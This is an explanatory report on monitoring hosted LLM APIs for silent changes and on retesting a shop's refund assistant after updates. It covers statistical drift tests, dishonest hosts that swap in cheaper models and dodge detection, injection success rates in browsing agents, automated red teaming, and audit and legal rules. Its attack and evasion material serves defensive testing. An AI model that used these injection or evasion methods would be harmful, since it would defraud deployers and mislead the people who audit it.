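The entries for March 2025 come from Cai and colleagues. The two entries on GPT-5.4 come from a developer's tests in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, so they are less certain than documentation would be. A user in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, writes that OpenAI's reasoning models haven't returned log-probabilities since o1-preview. The shop can send one request to find out whether its own model returns them.

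Without log-probabilities, the shop may still be able to run a cheap test on text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where two first tokens are almost exactly tied. If the scores of the two tokens are $z_1$ and $z_2$ and the randomness setting, or temperature, is $T$, the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{(z_1 - z_2)/T}.$$

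When two tokens have exactly the same score, the model picks each one half the time. If an update then raises one score by 0.01 and the temperature $T$ is 0.001, the ratio of their probabilities becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, and the model almost never picks the other token. With most prompts, one token leads clearly, and the same small update has no visible effect.

In a search of 131 endpoints, 78 per cent had at least one such prompt. Hourly monitoring with five prompts would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices and reach a score of about 0.9 on a similar set of altered models. Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected a Mistral model to a different one.

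The method needs a temperature at or near zero and a visible first token. It failed at two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, the company's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for log-probabilities and, for models from Claude 4.7 onwards, returns an error for any temperature below 1. A team that uses a recent Claude model through this interface therefore can't use this method or one based on log-probabilities, and has to compare longer samples.

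### Fixed behavioural probes

A probe is a fixed situation that the tester presents repeatedly, counting how often the model takes each action. This suits the support assistant because a request to call the refund tool matters more than how the reply begins.

Wang and colleagues built a general test of this kind. Each of 20 probes offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways of creating a calendar entry, and records which one it picks. Models have stable preferences among these tools. The test measures the squared distance between two tables of choice frequencies and again uses a permutation test. With 50 runs per probe, it takes 1,000 requests and costs less than $1. It distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models and raised no false alarms when comparing a model with itself.

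The tool-choice test also gave few false alarms when only the system prompt changed. In 15 such trials, it reported a different model once, whereas the MMD test on text did so ten times.

Wang and colleagues count those ten results as errors because the weights were the same. But if the shop's provider added a hidden instruction to be more accommodating, the shop would want to know, and a test that ignores system prompts could miss it. Running both tests would help narrow down the cause. If the wording has changed but the choice of tools hasn't, a new hidden prompt is more likely than a new model.

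The shop can also write probes for its own tasks. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026 position paper on research that relies on hosted models, recommends a small set of probes that checks the format of replies, tool calls and refusals. It also recommends storing the set with a record of the configuration and a script to rerun it. One probe could be a complaint without a photo, where the assistant should ask for the photo. Another could be a request for €140, where the assistant shouldn't call the refund tool.

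The shop needs about 140 runs of a probe before a change and 140 after to detect a fall from 95 to 85 per cent in how often the assistant asks for a photo, with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false alarm rate. It should send each probe both through the whole assistant and directly to the API with a prompt that never changes. If only the results from the whole assistant shift, the cause is probably in the shop's own components, and the configuration record should show where.

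### Providers that substitute models on purpose

The tests described so far assume that nobody is trying to defeat them. A dishonest host could advertise a large model and save money by serving a cheaper one. This is mainly a concern with resellers and other third-party hosts. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which 11 of 24 reseller endpoints failed an identity check.

Cai and colleagues tried several detection methods against such a host. When the host served a quantized version of the right model, classifiers trained to recognise models by their style were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmarks hardly helped either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a general knowledge test and its 8-bit version scored 77.8. Asking the model to identify itself revealed at most its family, and a hidden prompt could make it name a different one.

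The MMD test detected quantized versions of three smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, far below the median detection rate that Gao and colleagues had reported, so the published rate may not hold for a new model. The test worked better on 70-billion-parameter models, but when the host took a fifth of its replies from the quantized version and the rest from the genuine model, it detected the substitution no more often than it raised false alarms.

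Log-probabilities gave the strongest evidence, but the tester needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison. A host can also withhold log-probabilities, or recognise likely test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a newer test for partial substitution. The tester runs the advertised model locally and calculates how likely it would be to produce each of the API's replies. Honest hosts use different randomness settings, which makes all their replies somewhat more or less probable, so the test corrects for that before counting the replies that remain very unlikely. With 200 requests, it detected a 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged honest endpoints in at most 6.9 per cent of audits. But in one setting it never detected an older release of the same size. It also requires the model's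 weights, so the shop couldn't use it on GPT or Claude.

Testers can make evasion harder by keeping their probes secret and replacing them often. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a small model fine-tuned to imitate a larger one passed the probes it had been trained on but failed new ones. Mixing in genuine replies from the larger model was a better way to evade detection, but only when they made up around 40 to 50 per cent of all replies, which reduces the savings from using the smaller model.

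A trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor, could settle whether a model has changed, because the chip produces a signed statement of exactly which software and weights it has loaded. Cai and colleagues found that total output fell by less than 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests, although the first token took 16 per cent longer to arrive. This check only works if the provider offers it and the customer trusts the chip's manufacturer.

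### False alarms from daily tests

A 5 per cent false alarm rate is high for a test that the shop runs every day. If nothing changes and the tests are independent, the shop can expect $365 \times 0.05 \approx 18$ false alarms a year. The chance of at least one in the first 30 days is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79 per cent.

Real changes would be hard to pick out among the false alarms. Suppose the provider changes the model four times a year and the test has an 80 per cent chance of catching each change. The shop would get about three real alarms and 18 false ones a year, so only 15 per cent would be real. Staff would probably stop investigating alarms within a few months.

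Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would leave about one false alarm every three years, but the test would miss more small changes unless the shop collected larger samples. The shop could instead act only on two alarms in a row. At the 5 per cent level, independent daily tests would produce two in a row by chance about once a year. Daily tests aren't fully independent if they all use the same baseline, because an unrepresentative baseline makes every later day look different. A large baseline, collected over several days, reduces that risk.

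Chauvin and colleagues had a harder version of this problem because they tested 189 endpoints every hour. They reported a change only if the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. The 37 changes they reported are therefore fairly credible, but they probably missed smaller ones.

### Why an alarm says nothing about security

All these statistics measure how far apart two samples are, but not the direction of the change. Swapping the "before" and "after" samples in the MMD formula gives the same number, so an update that makes the assistant easier to defraud would produce the same result as one that reverses it.

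The size of the distance isn't a good guide either. Gao and colleagues compared it with the difference in accuracy on programming tasks, and it explained only about 39 per cent of the variation. An update that makes every reply a little more formal could produce a large distance and leave the refund decisions unchanged. Another might raise a fraudster's success rate from 1 to 3 per cent and hardly affect replies to ordinary complaints or the first token after the letter "x". The shop can use an alarm to decide when to rerun its attack tests, but months without an alarm don't prove that the old results still hold.

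## Retesting after a change

After a prompt edit, a model upgrade or a monitoring alarm, the shop doesn't know which findings from its last review still hold. It can't commission a new review every time, so it needs tests that its own staff can run. Most of these come from a regression suite, a stored set of tests that the shop reruns after each change.

### From the change to a decision

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping the test suite small and frozen, with cases drawn from the application's main tasks and from known failures. The suite runs automatically when the model version changes, when somebody edits a prompt template or the retriever's ranking of passages, and after a major update to the documents. The shop should add changes to tool descriptions, filters and settings to that list. Audit standards and laws may require further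 retesting.

For the support assistant, the suite would contain the attacks from the last review, both successful and failed. It would also need ordinary complaints that deserve a refund, because otherwise an assistant that refused every refund would pass.

Running everything after every edit would be wasteful, so the shop first classifies the change and then chooses the tests:

| Change | What to rerun |
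|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Refund and refusal cases, many runs each |
| New documents from a known source | Stored questions whose retrieved passages have changed |
| A new source of documents, such as case notes | All indirect injection tests, plus new ones for that source |
| New chunking, embedding model or reranker | Poisoning, injection and permission tests |
| New or reworded tool description | Tests of every tool, including the old ones |
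| New model | The whole suite, plus newly developed attacks |
| Code that checks or pays refunds | Code review and ordinary software tests |

A single prompt edit rarely justifies rerunning the full test suite, but eight edits in a month might. Running the full suite at fixed intervals would catch the combined effects of small changes.

The shop then runs the old and new configurations side by side, with the same requests, the same copy of the index and the same judge. It should alternate between the two configurations, because the provider's service could change during the test. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three successive OpenAI models by querying one after another over two weeks, so a fault during that time could have affected only one model. They published every reply, so anyone can rescore the replies with a different judge. The shop should store its replies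 too, since it may not be able to query the old model again.

The comparison has to look at outcomes, such as whether the assistant paid the refund, because the wording of replies varies anyway.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes three possible verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. A new version has regressed if

$$p_{\text{new}} < p_{\text{base}} - \delta,$$

where $p_{\text{base}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the shares of acceptable runs before and after the change, and $\delta$ is the largest drop the owner will tolerate. If there are too few runs to tell, the verdict is inconclusive and the shop needs more of them. It should choose $\delta$ before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to tolerate whatever drop it finds.

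If the new version fails, the shop keeps the old one. If a problem appears only after release, the shop can restore the prompt and index from copies, and it can return to the old model if the provider still offers it. The shop can't easily recover refunds already paid, so it makes sense to give a new version only a small share of conversations at first, with a refund limit below the usual €100.

### The drift statistic

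Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple number for comparing two versions of a system:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a request drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of requests the system receives, and $g_t(x)$ is the kind of outcome version $t$ produces, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. The tester estimates $D$ on the regression suite. If 8 of 200 stored requests lead to a different outcome after an update, the estimate is 4 per cent.

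Computing $D$ is useful mainly because it produces a list of requests to inspect. As Abbas and colleagues note, a change can be an improvement. If the assistant used to pay 8 undeserved refunds and now asks for a photo each time, $D$ is 4 per cent. It would also be 4 per cent if the assistant used to ask for a photo and now paid those refunds.

The statistic also misses changes within one kind of outcome. A €90 refund for a €60 kettle still counts as "refund", and a reply about delivery that includes another customer's address still counts as "answer". Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the content of replies separately.

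The formula treats each version as if it always chose the same outcome for the same request. Suppose the old version pays a particular request with probability $a$ and the new one with probability $b$. Two single runs then disagree with probability

$$a(1-b) + b(1-a).$$

If both versions pay 10 per cent of the time, their results differ in 18 per cent of comparisons although nothing has changed. If the old version pays half the time, the results differ in 50 per cent of comparisons however often the new version pays, even if it pays every time. The shop can reduce this problem by comparing the old version with itself as a baseline and by running each request many times.

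The estimate is also only as representative as the suite. A suite of mostly attacks won't show how many ordinary customers an update affects, and a sample of ordinary messages will contain few attacks. *RADE* is a conceptual paper and doesn't test the statistic on a real system.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a tester tries an attack 300 times and it never works. If the true success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

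$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

If an attack fails in all 300 attempts, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is below about 1 per cent. When all n attempts fail, $3/n$ is a good approximation of this upper limit. Thirty failures only show that the rate is below about 10 per cent, and it takes about 3,000 to get the limit down to 0.1 per cent. A fraudster with a script could still exploit a rate of 0.5 per cent, which 300 failures don't rule out.

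Comparing two versions takes more attempts because both results contain sampling error. For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number needed per version is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent false alarm rate and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives these figures:

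| Success rates to tell apart | Attempts per version |
|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 2% and 5% | 590 |
| 1% and 3% | 770 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 |

Testers would therefore need about 770 attempts with each wording to detect that the friendlier prompt had raised the fraudster's success rate from 1 to 3 per cent. Twenty attempts with each would be far too few, because a single success after the edit could easily be chance.

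A sequential test can save many of these attempts by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. Suppose the shop already knows that the old rate is 2 per cent and wants to detect a rise to 5 per cent. It keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each successful attack multiplies the score by $0.05/0.02 = 2.5$, and each failure multiplies it by $0.95/0.98 \approx 0.97$. The shop stops and concludes that the rate has risen if the score reaches 16, or that it hasn't if the score falls to 0.21. It would stop after four successes in the first 32 attempts, or if the first 51 attempts all failed. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this kind of test cut the number of runs by 78 per cent.

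A large suite produces false alarms, as daily tests do. If the shop tests 50 scenarios separately at the 5 per cent level, it can expect two or three to look worse by chance. It needs a stricter threshold for each scenario, or a second round of tests for the ones that look worse.

### Why one prompt needs many runs

The limit of 1 per cent after 300 failed attempts holds only if the attempts are independent. If the tester runs 30 attack texts ten times each, and each text either always works or never does, the repeats add no information. The limit is then close to 10 per cent, the same as for 30 attempts. Running a single text 300 times puts a limit on that text's success rate but provides little information about other texts.

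Running each attack text only once can miss attacks that work only some of the time. An attack that works one time in ten will fail a single test 90 per cent of the time. The chance of seeing it work at least once is 65 per cent with ten runs and over 99 per cent with 50.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten replies from each of 20 open models to each of 10,329 attack texts. They used the average harmfulness score of the ten replies as the attack's strength and the highest score as its success. In a retest, the average gives the expected harm per attempt, while the maximum is closer to what an attacker who keeps trying can get. The maximum tends to rise with the number of runs, so comparing the old and new versions fairly requires the same number of runs for each.

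*Test Before You Deploy* reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, and suggests that the cause was a silent change in the provider's infrastructure. Ordinary randomness could also produce this result, and only repeated runs on both days could have distinguished the two explanations.

Xu and Wu did repeat their tests. They put 900 benchmark questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times per question and model. They counted a question as changed only if the difference was statistically significant, after a correction for the number of questions, and amounted to at least 20 percentage points. On every benchmark and every upgrade, some questions got reliably better and others reliably worse. The table shows four of the nine comparisons:

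| Upgrade | Benchmark | Average score (points) | Questions better | Questions worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Hard mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Hard mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

In a check with shuffled model labels, the same procedure produced almost no false alarms. The paper also cites an earlier study of small open models, in which running each question only once missed 42 per cent of the questions that had reliably changed and flagged 25 per cent of those that hadn't.

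None of these questions tested security, and the method is too coarse for attacks that rarely succeed. It would not have counted a rise in an attack's success rate from 1 to 15 per cent as a change. But changing the model can also make some attacks succeed more often and others less often, as happened between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1.

GPT-5.6 Sol's drop in following instructions also depended on the scorer, shrinking from 3.9 points to 0.04 when the scorer tolerated small deviations in format. Such deviations may not matter to a customer reading a reply, but they might cause the shop's code to reject or mishandle a refund request.

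Grouping similar cases is a compromise between looking at single cases and taking one overall average. *CASPER* (2026) calls these groups slices and chooses which to test based on what changed. The shop could write 20 versions of a customer insisting that he has already sent the photo, and run each 30 times. That gives 600 attempts, enough to distinguish a success rate of 2 per cent from one of 5 per cent if the 20 versions work about equally often. If one version works far more often than the others, it belongs in its own group.

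### Cheaper ways to test

Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario. For 50 scenarios, the 5,000 runs would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents at $5 to $15 a run. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 test runs cost $227, or 3 cents each. The support assistant's short conversations would probably cost closer to 3 cents than $5 a run, but a deployer whose agent works for an hour on each task would need a cheaper method.

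One option is to predict the result of a full test from a few attacks. Helm and colleagues send the new system a small random selection of their 2,622 attacks and convert its replies into vectors. They then find the fully tested systems whose replies are most similar. The prediction combines those systems' known attack success rates with the new system's own results on the selected attacks.

They tried this on 79 models and on the small model that they had given 100 different system prompts. The task was to pick out the most susceptible quarter. A score of 1 would be perfect, and guessing would score about 0.25:

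| Probes | 79 models | One model, 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Ten probes are therefore enough for a rough ranking. The combined method improves on counting successful probes mainly when there are very few probes. Across the 79 models, it reduced the average error by about 5 percentage points with five probes, but by only 0.3 points with 50. A deployer that can run 50 probes could count the successful ones and not use the vectors.

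The method can't replace a full test for the shop. With 50 probes, chance can easily move a measured rate of 30 per cent by six or seven points, so the method is too imprecise to detect a rise from 1 to 3 per cent. It also needs a collection of similar systems that somebody has already tested. Helm and colleagues tested only single-message jailbreaks. The method could help a company with hundreds of assistants decide which to test first.

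Bhardwaj instead proposes using more of the information in each run, such as which tools the agent called and in what order. In the experiments, this detected 86 per cent of changes in behaviour, whereas counts of passes and failures detected none. Like the change detectors that compare samples of text, this method shows that the agent behaves differently but not whether it has become easier to attack.

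#### Running a new filter alongside the old one

*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network company Cisco updates its guardrails, the filters that check a model's input and output. Cisco never modifies a deployed version. It runs the new version alongside the old one in "shadow mode", where the new version processes the same traffic but blocks nothing. Staff compare how often each version flags messages, how many attacks it catches and how many harmless messages it would block. Customers then move to the new version gradually, and Cisco can move them back immediately.

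Cisco releases simple text-matching rules quickly because their effects are easy to predict, while new machine learning models take days to weeks. This is a sensible way to avoid disrupting customers, but Swanda and colleagues give no figures for how many attacks the system stops. Cisco also may not always have permission to use customers' real messages.

Shadow mode suits a filter because a filter only outputs a verdict. It is harder to use for the whole assistant. The shop would have to intercept the new version's refund requests to avoid paying twice. Once the new version asks a different question from the old one, the customer's next message no longer fits the new version's conversation, because the customer is answering the old version. The shop can compare the two versions' first replies, but needs simulated customers to compare later ones. Real traffic may also contain few attacks,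 so a week without incidents in shadow mode is weak evidence that the new version resists them.

#### Updates with a mathematical guarantee

Ideally, an update would come with a proof that it hasn't broken anything. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region $T$ around a model's current weights $\theta$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\theta', x, y)\right] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T,$$

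where $\phi$ measures how badly the model does on input $x$ with correct answer $y$, and $\delta$ is the worst acceptable average. To find such a region, they calculate upper and lower limits on the network's output for whole ranges of weights at once. An update that would leave the region gets moved back to a point inside it. The guarantee then holds whatever data or training method produced the update.

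The calculated limits become looser as networks get deeper and wider, so the safe region for a large model may allow almost no change to its early layers. The experiments used small image classifiers and classifiers that used language models' representations to label hate speech and product reviews. The guarantee covers average performance on a known kind of input, but an attacker looks for unusual inputs. The shop couldn't use the method on a provider's model because the method requires the model's weights, and it doesn't cover prompt edits or new documents.

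### Why a stored suite ages

A regression suite can become less informative even if the application never changes, because attackers revise their injections. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests of seven browsing agents, the original injections, mostly from real websites, succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 per cent of tasks. After revisions over up to 64 attempts, success rates rose to between 30.66 and 95.41 per cent, with an average of 78.79 per cent.

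The same difference appears when the testers add a defence. They put a detector, trained on other pages from the collection, in front of one of the agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. All figures are percentages:

| | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, original injections | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.9 | 60.4 |
| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.6 | 84.2 |
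| Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | 97.9 | 91.2 |

A tester who replayed only the stored injections would report that the detector had cut successful attacks by two-thirds, but it cut them by only a tenth against a persistent attacker. The detector still makes attackers work harder, and some will give up, but a fixed suite greatly exaggerates the benefit. These rates also assume that the attacker gets feedback after every failure, while somebody who hides text on a web page usually learns less about why it didn't work.

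The attacks in circulation also change, though more slowly. *BrowseSafe++* sorts real injections by type, position on the page and goal. By the end of 2025, the collection contained 481 combinations of the three. Another 133 appeared between January and September 2026, so a test suite last updated at the end of 2025 would have lacked 22 per cent of the 614 combinations known by September. New combinations were becoming rarer, with only 19 in the last quarter. A suite updated every few months could probably keep up with known kinds of attack, but it would still contain only fixed texts.

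A test suite also becomes less informative once the shop uses it to edit the prompt. Suppose 10 of 200 stored attacks work, and the staff edit the prompt until all 200 fail. The 200 failures no longer show that the attack success rate is below 1.5 per cent, because the staff chose the prompt that produced them. They may have fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked those ten texts. To find out, the shop needs attacks that nobody used while editing. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. The persistent set shows whether old problems have returned, while the fresh one gives a fairer estimate of how the assistant would handle new attacks.

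### Is there always another attack?

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every attack. That would mean the shop can't finish testing by adding more guardrails. The paper appeared in the journal IEEE Security & Privacy in May 2026, and NIST, where Vassilev works, presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating.

The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of all prompts that a policy forbids. This set is infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless words. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof. For a prompt $x$ in $\Gamma$ and a number $n$, consider the statement

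$$T:\ \text{every program that outputs } x \text{ is longer than } n \text{ bits}.$$

Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So $T$ is true for infinitely many prompts in $\Gamma$.

Suppose the checker could confirm $T$ for some prompt. One could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of $T$ for some prompt $x$, and then outputs $x$. The program consists of a fixed part and the number $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. If the fixed part has 10,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. It outputs $x$ and is much shorter than $n$ bits, so $T$ is false for $x$. Since the checker accepts only true statements, it can't confirm $T$ for any prompt, although $T$ is true for infinitely many.

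Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy doesn't follow from the proof. The statement the checker can't confirm is about the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without determining how short a program could print it. Vassilev even takes $x$ from the prompts that the policy blocks, and never shows that the checker would fail to recognise a harmful prompt as harmful.

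A filter that rejects every message is a counterexample, because it is a finite guardrail and no adversarial prompt gets past it. Such a filter is useless, but it shows that the conclusion can hold only for guardrails that let useful requests through, a condition the theorems do not include.

The version for real models, whose prompts have limited length, has a further problem when $n$ is large enough. Short programs can then output every forbidden prompt, so $T$ is false for all those prompts. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker doesn't accept $T$, but the theorem's conclusion is that there is a true statement the checker can't confirm.

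The conclusion may still be right in practice for any assistant that accepts free text and has to be useful. But even a valid proof that an attack exists would not show how likely anyone is to find it. A successful attack exists against both an assistant that fails one time in ten and one that fails once in $10^{30}$ attempts, but only the first needs urgent work. Vassilev accepts that the proof gives attackers no method for finding an attack.

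The theorem also cannot show that updating helps, because the updated guardrails are another finite set. The argument for updates is economic. According to NIST, Vassilev wants finding a new exploit to cost more than attackers can afford, and recommends constant red teaming, regular guardrail updates, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This is good advice, and the results of *BrowseSafe++* are a better reason to follow it than the theorem is.

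### Continuous automated red teaming

The shop could have a program attack its assistant every night. One model writes attacks, the assistant responds in a copy of the application where no real money moves, and a checker determines whether each attack achieved its goal. The attacking model then revises the attacks that failed. Unlike a regression suite, which reruns stored attacks, the program can find new ones.

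In *BrowseSafe++*, the search used an average of 17 attempts per task against the agent with the detector, or about 17,400 agent runs for 1,024 tasks. That would cost about $520 at Bhardwaj's 3 cents a run, or $87,000 to $261,000 at $5 to $15 a run. The shop could start with 50 attack goals and at most 64 attempts at each. At 3 cents a run, this would cost up to $96 a night, or about $35,000 a year. The model that writes the attacks costs extra. Weekly runs, plus one after every major change, would be enough for many deployers.

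Attackers succeed more often when they get more attempts. With the detector in place, their success rate rose from 69.6 per cent within 16 attempts to 84.2 per cent within 64. If the shop cut the number of attempts to save money, its assistant would appear safer than before. A fair comparison of two versions needs the same attacker, the same goals and the same number of attempts. A newer attacking model may be better at finding weaknesses, but if the shop uses one, it should also run it against the old version.

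The program covers only the routes and goals it was given. The *BrowseSafe++* attacker could change one passage on a page, but not the user's request or the rest of the page. An equivalent program for the shop might try thousands of hostile case notes without ever trying to claim ten small refunds from ten accounts. The checker has to inspect what happened in the application, because the agent can complete the user's legitimate task and still carry out the attack. It did both in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something in the application despite the detector.

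Automated attackers and defences can also become too well adapted to each other. If the shop trains its filter every week on the attacks its program found, the program's success rate will probably fall, partly because the filter has adapted to the kinds of attack that program tends to produce. Using a different attacking model for the final test would help show whether the filter has also improved against other attacks.

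Human testers are most useful where the program lacks a goal or a reliable judge. At Cisco, analysts correct automatically written reports on new attacks, look for cases where a rule would block innocent customers, and check whether automated labels still match human judgement. In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was off about GPT-4o, although no test measured it. At the shop, an employee who has handled refund fraud for years could spend a day each quarter trying to cheat the assistant, and the program could then turn each successful trick into hundreds of variations.

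## What audit standards and laws require when a system changes

A card company, a business customer or a law may also require the shop to retest its assistant. Most of these rules depend on whether a change is "significant" or "substantial". None of the binding rules defines those words for system prompts or retrieval indexes, so the shop or its auditor usually has to decide whether a change qualifies.

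### Card payments

Shops that accept cards must follow PCI DSS, a security standard that the card industry enforces through contracts. Version 4.0.1, reproduced in WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*, requires a penetration test from inside the network at least every 12 months and after "any significant infrastructure or application upgrade or change". The tester must be qualified and independent but may be an employee. WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed* sets the same schedule for tests from outside the network.

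The assistant is probably outside the scope of PCI DSS if its refund tool sends only an order number and an amount to a payment company, and it has no route to systems that handle card data. However, companies must reconfirm the scope every year and after a significant change, according to Kroll's *The Impact of PCI DSS 4.0 on Organizational Penetration Testing Strategies*.

For systems in scope, the standard's examples of significant changes include major software upgrades and changes in how card data flows. A new model fits the first example fairly well. Adding a sentence about tone to the prompt doesn't, although it may help a fraudster just as much. Nightly additions to the index can hardly count as significant changes, because the shop would then need a penetration test every day.

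### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI framework

If the shop bought its assistant from a software company, it might ask for that company's SOC 2 report. An independent accountant writes the report, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For a Type 1 report, the accountant evaluates the design of the company's controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

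Neither type measures resistance to prompt injection. Suppose the company requires a second employee to approve every prompt edit. At eight edits a month, a Type 2 auditor could sample the year's 96 edits and check for approvals. The auditor might find that somebody had bypassed the review, as happened at xAI in May 2025, but wouldn't find out that an approved sentence about tone had made fraud easier.

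No single change triggers a new SOC 2 report. The next Type 2 report should describe significant changes during its period, so a customer may read about a new model many months after the switch. The change management criteria cover infrastructure, data, software and procedures, a scope broad enough to include prompts and indexed documents. But if the model provider updates the model without telling the software company, nobody at the company approves the change, and the auditor has no record of it to sample.

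ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate applies to the organisation, not to a particular version of its assistant. The standard requires a new risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, and the organisation decides which changes are significant. Zhou and colleagues compared the standard with six security goals for model services and found that its controls address five of them only at the level of general management.

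NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. Its advice on monitoring systems after release includes change management, but it does not specify when a new security review is needed.

### FedRAMP replaces permission with notice

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for certifying cloud services that federal agencies use. Companies used to need permission before they made a significant change to a certified service, but in February 2026 the programme let them send notices instead. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes the old requirement as one of the largest incentives companies had to build separate government versions of their products.

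FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes into three types:

| Type | Example | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Normal fixes in a regular development cycle | None |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal customer data to new services | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects federal customer data in a new way | At least 30 and 10 business days before starting, within 5 after finishing, and within 5 after verification |

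These rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027 for services that are already certified. Services with the older Rev5 certification have a grace period until 1 June.

Suppose a company sold the support assistant to a federal agency. Nightly index updates and most prompt edits would probably count as routine changes, while moving to a newer model from the same provider seems adaptive. Switching to another provider's model could be transformative, because the examples of transformative changes include replacing a critical outside service that handles a significant portion of information. Even a transformative change wouldn't automatically require a new penetration test. The company should have an independent assessor review the plan, but the review should cover only security decisions that need human validation.

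FedRAMP, quoting NIST, defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". An engineer can often judge in advance whether a new firewall meets that definition, but to classify a prompt edit, the company might have to run the same attack tests that a significant change would require. The company must at least keep a record of how it classified each change so that FedRAMP can check its reasoning afterwards.

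FedRAMP is phasing out its older continuous monitoring process, under which companies analysed the security impact of each significant change. They still have to attach an impact analysis to every notice.

### The EU AI Act and the refund assistant

"Provider" has a broader meaning in the AI Act than it usually has in writing on this subject. It covers whoever puts an AI system on the market or into service, so the shop could be the provider of its own assistant, while OpenAI or Anthropic would be the provider of the general-purpose model inside it.

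The Act's strictest rules for permitted systems apply to high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and credit scoring as examples. Handling a shop's refunds isn't among them. The Commission states in its answers to frequent questions that the evolution of an AI system has no legal implications in principle, except for high-risk systems. The shop does have to tell customers that they are talking to an AI. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the transparency duties that include this one have applied since 2 August 2026.

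A prompt edit could make the assistant high-risk. If an employee told it to decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, it would probably be doing credit scoring, even though nobody had changed its code or model.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the first formal amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the two new dates, which are the last two in this list:

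| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including transparency duties for chatbots |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into products |

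High-risk systems already in use when the rules take effect generally come under them only after a significant modification. An owner might therefore put off switching to a safer model to stay outside the law.

### When a modification is substantial

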